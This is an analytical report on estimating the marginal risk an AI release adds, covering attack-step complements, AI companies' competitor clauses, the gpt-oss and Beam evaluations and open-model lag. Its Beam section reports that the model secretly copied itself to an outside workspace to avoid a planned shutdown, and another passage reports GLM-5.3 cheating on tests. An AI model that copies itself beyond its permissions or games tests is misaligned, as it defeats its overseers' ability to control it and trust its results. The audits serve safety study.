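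When an attacker can complete a step by more than one route, improving one route usually improves the step's chance of success by a smaller amount. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw. If each route works half the time, independently of the other, at least one works 75% of the time. Raising one route's success rate by 40 points, to 90%, raises the step's success rate by only 20 points, to 95%. The two routes partly substitute for each other, but the step as a whole still complements the rest of the attack.

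### Why the order matters

When an attack has two hard steps, it is difficult to say how much risk each AI skill adds. Suppose attackers complete each step 10% of the time, so the attack succeeds 1% of the time. One new AI skill raises the success rate of the first step to 50%, and another does the same for the second.

| Skills available | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Only the first | 5% |
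| Only the second | 5% |
| Both | 25% |

Whichever skill arrives first adds 4 percentage points. The other then adds 20, although it is no better than the first, because the two skills are complements. In the earlier example, the later of two equally good models added nothing because it was a substitute for the first.

Each skill alone would add 4 points, which accounts for 8 of the 24 points by which success increased. The other 16 points exist only because attackers have both skills. Removing either skill would therefore cut success by 20 points. Adding those two cuts gives 40 points, more than the whole increase, because it counts the shared 16 points twice. Nothing about the attack determines how to split those 16 points between the skills.

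The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the increase among the skills. The analyst lists every order in which the skills could arrive, works out what each skill adds in each order, and averages each skill's results. Here there are two orders, so each skill gets (4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12 points. The shares always add up to the total, and skills that contribute equally get equal shares. If the second skill had raised its step only to 20%, the total increase would have been 9 points, with 6 for the first skill and 3 for the second.

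Murray and colleagues use a version based on logarithms. Raising one step's chance of success from 10% to 50% multiplies the overall chance by five whether or not the other step has improved, so the order makes no difference on a logarithmic scale. In the unequal case, this version gives the first skill 70% of the increase instead of 67%. But estimating how many more attacks will succeed requires converting back to ordinary numbers, and the order then matters again.

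A Shapley division is useful for comparing contributions, for instance to decide which skills to study first. Developers who had agreed to share the cost of better defences might also accept it as a fair way to divide that cost. But it doesn't predict how much risk a release will add. Releasing one of the two skills adds 20 points if the other is already public and 4 if the other never becomes public, so a developer who reported the Shapley value of 12 would be wrong in either case.

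The shares also depend on what the analyst counts as a contributor. If the analyst adds the attackers' money or the victims' poor security to the list, the AI skills may get a smaller share of the same harm, even though removing those skills would still prevent just as many attacks.

### Cyberattacks step by step

Murray and colleagues applied this reasoning to real estimates in their models of nine kinds of cyberattack, published in December 2025. In their fullest example, criminals use ransomware to lock the data of firms with 75 to 250 employees and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, the criminals have a 50% to 90% chance of completing each of nine steps. The chance of completing all nine is only 6.4%, though no single step looks like much of an obstacle. With 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year and about $0.8 million of harm per success, the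 expected harm is roughly $102 million a year.

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income in their model to the whole population of such criminals. They got about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to one published estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024. The check assumes that every criminal earns about the same, and it tests only the baseline, not the effect of AI.

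*Quantitative AI risk assessment* estimated the effect of AI using two sets of test problems: Cybench, which comes from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies had paid people to report. Experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a step if they had an AI that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. The paper left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could hardly improve those. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them. The paper reports that this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

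For a cheaper panel of experts, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five specialists with different backgrounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such panels in general, since they could supply thousands of estimates and keep up with changing threats. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the five steps that AI might improve.

| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With an AI that solves all the test problems |
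|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps, with the other four unchanged | 6.4% | about 10% | about 13% |

The last row multiplies the most likely values, which gives only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues instead combined the full ranges of the estimates by random sampling. The row still shows how small gains build up. With the AI of late 2025, no step improves by more than 11 percentage points, but the overall chance of success rises by about 60%. A company that examined each step separately might have called all five gains minor.

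The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be over ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Two panels can therefore agree about how AI affects each step and still disagree widely about how much harm it does.

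The table and the human experts' estimates may also differ on which step matters most. In the table, running the attackers' software gains most from the AI of late 2025. In the experts' estimates, according to SaferAI's post, gaining higher privileges accounted for most of the rise in success with that AI, while spreading to other machines contributed little. With an AI that could solve all the test problems, the gains were spread more evenly. The two sets of results are calculated slightly differently, which may explain part of the difference.

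In a Shapley analysis of all nine scenarios, no factor consistently drove the change in risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts explained that more attempts would raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure, and AI removes neither obstacle. For attacks on large power companies, they thought late-2025 AI couldn't yet help much with the most sophisticated work, but a model able to solve all the problems probably could. If they are right, the risk could stay nearly flat through several generations of models and then jump.

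### How uncertain the estimates are

The ranges behind these figures are wide. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' 90% ranges ran from 18% to 93% for the chance of entering the network and from about 4 to 58 for the number of criminal groups. The human experts didn't always judge their own uncertainty well. Experts should be less sure of estimates that are far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and an expert's uncertainty varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that, with AI, a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline.

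The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. The dip from 61% to 60% in the table may be an example of this, or just noise. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one model simulated them all.

Correlations between the factors in a risk model cause further trouble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that 5 factors have 10 possible pairwise correlations and 10 factors have 45. Most current models treat the factors as uncorrelated, which is rarely justified.

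If the 10% of attackers who can do the first hard step are the same people who can do the second, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, not the 1% expected if the two abilities were independent. Raising only one step to 50% then adds nothing, because still only 10% of attackers can do the other. Raising both can add 40 percentage points. Murray and colleagues avoid treating the steps as independent by asking for the chance of completing each step among attackers who have completed the one before. But in their model, the number of attackers still doesn't grow when attacks become more profitable.

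In their earlier work on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues proposed a network of linked probabilities in which a change in one AI ability updates everything that depends on it. Such a network can represent how one skill makes others more dangerous, but someone has to estimate every link, and there is little data on new kinds of attack to base those estimates on.

A critic who commented on SaferAI's post would rather describe a model to experts and ask them directly for the total annual damage. Experts could then allow for changes that a fixed chain of steps leaves out, such as more criminals turning to a profitable attack or defenders spending more as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The critic answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, the chain of steps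 only hides their disagreement. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but hasn't had the time or money.

The critic has a good case if the aim is a single figure for total risk, but a weaker one for judging a single skill. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That fivefold rise is for the whole set, and doesn't show what any one ability would add alone.

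SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents, and doing so may get harder. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals use AI in less obvious ways, attacks without AI will become difficult to observe, which would leave the models without a current baseline.

The AI in these models is also out of date. In late 2025, the best AI systems solved about 55% of the Cybench problems they were tested on and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level security problems, which no AI system could solve before April 2025.

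Those problems still test skills separately, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations. Such exercises provide better evidence about complements, because a model that can do only 31 of the 32 steps will fail. They don't show whether a criminal group would have everything else it needs.

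### Money, equipment and agent software

Attackers need much that an AI model doesn't provide. Some of the experts who worked with Murray and colleagues thought that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business wasn't technical. One established group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners, and a group needs a reputation that victims take seriously. The simulated experts mentioned teamwork, criminal contacts and about $1 million in funds. Where the lack of these things is the main obstacle, better AI may bring in few new attackers, but a group that already has them and lacks technical skill could gain a great deal from it.

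Equipment works the same way. A model that could design a nuclear weapon would add little for people without nuclear material, like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, but it could add a lot for a state that had the material and no design. Laboratory trials measure only what AI adds once people have the equipment.

AI can provide some complements itself. It may help attackers plan an operation or decide what to do next, which Murray and colleagues think could let more people attempt one. Their test problems only partly measure this.

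Agent software, another complement, lets a model use tools, run programs and continue through many steps without a person directing each one. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including such software, rather than the model alone. An unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone publishes a better agent program for it. This is harder to deal with for an open-weight model, since its developer can't recall it. Anterola and colleagues write that publishing a model's weights may create more risk than offering the same model online, partly because open-weight models are easy to build into autonomous tools.

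Slow defenders can also make an AI's skill at finding software flaws more dangerous. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that AI may find flaws faster than people can repair them. Once a developer publishes a repair, attackers can learn of the flaw and exploit it on computers whose owners haven't yet installed the update. The risk from flaw-finding, including by open-weight models, therefore depends partly on how quickly organisations update their software.

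### The missing piece

A skill may look harmless because attackers can't yet do much with it. Murray and colleagues note that a skill may be below the level of concern by itself but not when combined with another. The other skill may come from a different model, so models that are each safe on their own may be more harmful together.

Fluent writing in a foreign language is one such skill. In the ransomware example, only about 30% of victims pay, the lowest probability of any step in the chain. Some experts thought AI could make criminals more persuasive, especially in a language they write badly. Others thought payment depended mainly on company policy, and that professional negotiators would easily outdo an AI.

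If better writing by AI did raise the share of victims who pay from 30% to 60%, the criminals' average income from a successful attack would double, from $165,000 to $330,000. The victims' average loss would rise by only 20%, from $815,000 to $980,000, because most of that loss is the cost of recovery. The larger effect might come later, if the extra income attracted more criminals.

A skill can be necessary for an attack without adding risk, so this argument doesn't make every skill risky. Attackers need to read, type and do arithmetic, but those who can already read gain nothing from a model that reads for them, just as perfecting an easy step in the first example added almost nothing.

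The difficulty of an attack's other steps also limits how much risk any one skill can add. If attackers would complete the other steps only once in a thousand attempts, even perfect help with the remaining step can't raise the overall success rate above 0.1%. That may still be too high for an attack that could kill millions of people. Because of this limit, anyone who calls a skill dangerous needs to estimate how hard the rest of the attack is, and should also say which attackers lack the skill and why they couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

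Even when a skill adds risk, restricting it may not be the best response. Blocking any necessary step stops the attack, so a company can usually keep offering translation and restrict help with a more specialised step that few honest users need.

A claim that a skill adds almost no risk may be true only while another step remains hard. A developer who makes that claim should name the step and retest the skill when a new model, tool or service makes the step easier.

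## Taking rival models as the baseline for release

AI companies often compare a new model with their rivals' models when they decide how strongly to protect it. They publish their rules for this in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will assess and limit the most severe risks. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models.

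### What the frameworks allowed in 2025

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical" and commits to safeguards for models that reach these levels. In April 2025 it added a section for the case in which another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only if it:

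1. has rigorously confirmed that this has happened,
2. judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
3. acknowledges the change publicly, and
4. keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The fourth condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot if the rival had almost none. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

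Anthropic's clause became broader. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only in consultation with government authorities. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

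Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision, under which it may lower the recommended security against theft of a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This makes sense if the other model's weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing an equivalent. It makes less sense if the other model is available only online, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users, and a stolen copy would come without those controls.

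Meta's test was the hardest for a model to fail. Meta counted a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had identified, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose Meta and a rival each develop a model that makes some attack possible for the first time. Once the rival releases its model, the attack can happen without Meta's, so Meta's model does not meet the threshold. If Meta releases first, the rival can use the same reasoning. After both releases, neither model is uniquely enabling, although the attack would still be impossible if neither company had released its model.

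The test is also hard to apply to probabilities. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 10%, most of the danger would come from the model, but the attack could still have happened without it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that if a rival had already released a dangerous model without safeguards, lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI made the related point that such a release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. This applies the earlier argument for a post-AI baseline to safeguards instead of releases.

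Williams and colleagues think the fear of falling behind less careful rivals may be another reason, though none of the six frameworks mentioned it. They point out that strong safeguards can also bring commercial advantages by attracting customers and staff and preparing a company for future regulation.

Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. People sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict official oversight. No comparable authority supervised the AI companies when they wrote their clauses.

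### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on February 24. It drops Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The clause about competitors was an exception to that commitment. The new policy divides the safeguards into those that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do and those that it recommends for the whole industry.

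Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger protection if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken its existing safeguards. But it once required security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of more dangerous future models, and it now makes this a recommendation for the industry.

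Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

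By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of them apply only to models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
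- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The first two commitments don't cover the case Anthropic says it is worried about, in which it has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it can still choose to pause in that case, but it has not promised to.

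The new policy makes Anthropic's reliance on comparisons with rivals more visible. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

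Anthropic can still use one baseline to assess danger and another to justify a release. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would attract less attention. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they feared that under the old exception it would be tempted to understate the risk it added. On balance they prefer a weaker promise that the company will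 keep.

### gpt-oss against open and closed models

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would not have been enough to assess possible misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a worst-case version that they had trained to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

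In biology, they compared this version with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. Comparing it with the open models showed what gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. The comparison with o3 was closer to a test of absolute risk, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known biological threats.

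On OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four further tests, on which gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model. Its lead over the others was small or uncertain on most of OpenAI's tests, but clear on a new set of questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures.

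In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity, so the results don't show how much hacking ability it added beyond what other open models already offered.

They concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They acknowledged that the biology comparison was uneven because they had not given the other open models the same extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens their conclusion. But they compared models only by test scores, which could weaken it, because a model that is easier to retrain or makes fewer errors in ordinary use could add risk even if its scores were the same.

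OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public. But that is also a reason to give the comparison less weight, because if OpenAI overestimates rival models, it can't add safeguards later to compensate. Wallace and colleagues themselves recommended considering absolute risk as well, since a series of small advances could still lead to a dangerous open model.

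### Beam's "Limited" rating

In November 2026 Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model "Limited" in four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the company's framework, a "Limited" model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threats that exist, relative to comparable open-weight models. A very capable model can therefore receive this rating if comparable open-weight models are already available.

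The biology results show how much an estimate of added risk depends on which models are used for comparison. Reflection AI tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on four sets of written questions from SecureBio.

| Subject of the questions | Beam's score | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
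| Virology | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Beam looks alarming compared with the experts. It scored at least 15 percentage points above the expert reference on every set and almost twice the reference on human pathogens. The comparison isn't exact because the experts answered different selections of questions on some sets. Written questions also don't test laboratory work.

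Compared with other open models, Beam looks ordinary. Its first place on human pathogens means little because the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other on 100 questions. All 13 models beat the expert reference. Beam came eleventh on two multi-step, computer-based design tasks.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial that gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten of them used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. An expert then scored the plans on 14 criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

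Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, nine with Beam and eight with Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection AI called it evidence of only a slight safety advantage. Some of that advantage may be temporary, because users can retrain an open model not to refuse. In the company's other tests, Beam refused or redirected 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63% for Kimi K3.

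The company also concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial can't support this because it had no group without AI. Kimi K3 might have helped the person who scored 56 a great deal, or that person might have done as well with a search engine. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional success. One of the ten people who used Beam scored above zero, so the true share could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

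In cybersecurity, the two best models solved 31 of 50 practice challenges. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the medium ones, and came second on the hard ones. It outperformed every other Western open model but not the leading open models overall. Attackers can download models from any country, so Reflection AI was right to include Chinese models in its comparison. Without them, Beam would have appeared to advance what attackers can do.

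The next table sets out what follows for each release under four baselines.

| Baseline | gpt-oss | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Other open-weight models | Small increase in biology, unknown in cybersecurity | Little or no increase |
| Closed models | No clear increase over o3 | No direct comparison in biology |
| Human experts | Better on some written biology questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Better on all four sets of biology questions |
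| The world of 2023 | Unknown, probably an increase | Unknown, probably a larger increase |

The first row best estimates how much more misuse each release would make possible on the day it came out. The last row matters more to anyone preparing for attacks, but neither company measured it. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it added little to the 2025 baseline, and gpt-oss then became part of the 2026 baseline as one of the 12 models Reflection AI compared with Beam.

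### Whether a company can check its rivals

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards to match a rival's has to find out whether the rival's model is dangerous and whether that model has equivalent safeguards, and then show that weaker safeguards on its own model would not meaningfully increase total risk. They consider all three steps difficult, and the frameworks did not explain how companies would carry them out.

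Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test scores, which the rival may have measured differently or exaggerated.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret to stop attackers from studying them or competitors from copying them, and other safeguards aren't visible in a model's answers. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and competition gives them a reason to think poorly of their rivals' safeguards.

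Either kind of mistake can hide real risk. In the earlier invented example, novices succeeded in 12 attacks a year with the new model and 12 with the rival's, so the new model added none. Suppose the rival's model actually finds flaws in 40 of the 100 test programs, not 60. Novices would then succeed 8 times a year with it, and the new model would add 4 attacks. If instead the two models are equally good but the rival has hidden safeguards that stop half the attacks, the new model would add 6.

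Open-weight rivals are much easier to check than closed ones, because anyone can download and test them. But OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain every rival for its study of gpt-oss, and SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out. Companies have even less access to closed rivals. OpenAI could test a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions only because it owned the model. Companies can collaborate on safety evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but each still has to trust what the other chooses to share.

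Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. This matters more now that its default has changed. Under the old policy, it needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could lower its safeguards, so uncertainty tended to keep them high. Now it has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so uncertainty tends to leave its safeguards where they are.

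### Accidents and loss of control

Even a perfect comparison with rivals would show only how much risk of misuse a model adds, because accidents don't depend on whether attackers can switch models. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous health advice once in every million conversations, and its developer weakens the safeguards so that this happens twice in every million. If people have 50 million conversations with it a month, it will give 50 more dangerous answers each month, however unsafe rival chatbots are.

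A new model causes no extra accidents if all its users would otherwise have talked to an equally unreliable rival. But if it attracts people who did not use AI before, or encourages existing users to use AI more, accidents increase with the number of conversations. Williams and colleagues expect harm to users' mental health to increase in the same way, and think broader harms from how AI changes institutions and incentives might do so too.

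The existence of rival models is least reassuring for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. As with the careless virus laboratories discussed earlier, each independent model adds nearly all of its own risk to the total. It could add more than that, since escaped systems might share code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse.

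Reflection AI partly recognised this difference. It based Beam's "Limited" rating for loss of control on whether people can still monitor the model, test it reliably and intervene, not only on whether other models are equally risky. It also had an AI auditor put Beam through 16 simulated scenarios, each about 20 times. Beam never resisted shutdown and never weakened human oversight. But in one scenario, when it learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. It did this without telling anyone, and typically after acknowledging that it was not allowed.

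Reflection AI says Beam copied itself to complete the task rather than to survive, and notes that the audits don't show whether Beam could get past real controls. Several other models never tried to copy themselves, but some of them had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. If some of the other models had copied themselves as often as Beam did, Beam would have looked normal for an open model, but its own chance of escaping would have been the same.

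## How the spread of a capability changes its marginal risk

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to cheaper, open or less protected models. As a capability spreads, more attackers can get it, and each new model that has it usually adds less risk than the first one did. If a company estimates the risk its new model adds by comparing it with rivals' models, the estimate may be wrong within months because the rivals catch up.

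### How a skill spreads

AI capabilities spread partly because they become cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. Attackers can therefore soon run models with a new skill on their own computers.

Developers also publish the weights of strong models, which makes the models' skills available to everyone at once. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights eleven days later. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged it the strongest open model so far.

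Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation explains at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability, and that catching up is cheaper than inventing something new anyway. If so, stopping distillation would slow the spread only a little. But Lambert was judging from the outside, and only Moonshot knows what it trained the model on.

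Theft is the fastest way for a capability to spread. A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gets its full ability, without the safeguards, and the rest of the world may not find out.

An earlier Interconnects article describes how open models drastically cut the cost of tasks that closed models could already do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If open and closed models improve at the same speed, the lag between them stays constant, but attackers who use open models still become more capable every month.

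Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this pattern. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open models' lag in hacking ability broadly held between July and December, while their ability rose. On three simulated networks, Moonshot's newest open-weight model did about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June.

### How far behind open models are

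Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on December 3 with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

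How far open models lag depends on the day you measure it. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what the leading companies have internally.

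*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag using an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on the institute's own tests and found a smaller lag than the 6 to 10 months seen in most of 2025.

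| Source | Date | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 5 months, from the two models' release dates |

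In the table, open models appear to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026, so its lag was two months shorter in hacking.

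Test scores can also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public sets but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because public questions and their answers end up in the training data. A model can also cheat during a test. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at attacks with several stages but broke its instructions in other exercises.

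An older ability may still be dangerous if it is cheap to use. AISI found that open models cost much less to run than the closed models they match, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A lower price can raise the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula, even if the chance of success stays the same.

### From whether to when

Holding a model back can prevent the harm attackers would have done before they got the same skill elsewhere. People who say "others will have it soon" often mean that holding the model back is pointless, but that doesn't follow even if their prediction is right.

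Suppose that a skill adds h incidents a month, and that an equally good and equally accessible substitute will arrive in L months. After that, attackers have the skill whatever the first developer did. Releasing it now therefore adds about:

extra incidents = h × L

At 2 incidents a month, early release adds 12 incidents if a substitute is 6 months away, but only 6 if it is 3 months away. Using a cybersecurity lag of 6 months instead of an overall lag of 3 months can thus double the estimate.

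Defenders improve their defences during the six months. If this halves the harm after three months, early release adds 2 a month for the first three months and 1 a month for the next three, for a total of 9. This assumes that defenders would have made the same progress if the developer had held the model back. They may not have, because people often don't fix a weakness until someone shows them that it matters.

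The next table compares the possibilities over nine months. In the last two rows, defenders need to have the skill for three months before they can halve the harm.

| Defences | Incidents if released now | Incidents if held back for six months | Added by early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Defenders get the skill now in either case | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Defenders get the skill only when attackers do | 12 | 6 | 6 |

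Holding the model back from everyone prevents 6 incidents, and letting defenders use it in the meantime prevents 9. The difference is larger if three months of work would end the harm completely. In that case, if nobody can start the work until attackers have the skill, a delay prevents nothing because the same 6 incidents happen half a year later. If defenders can start early, the delay prevents all 6.

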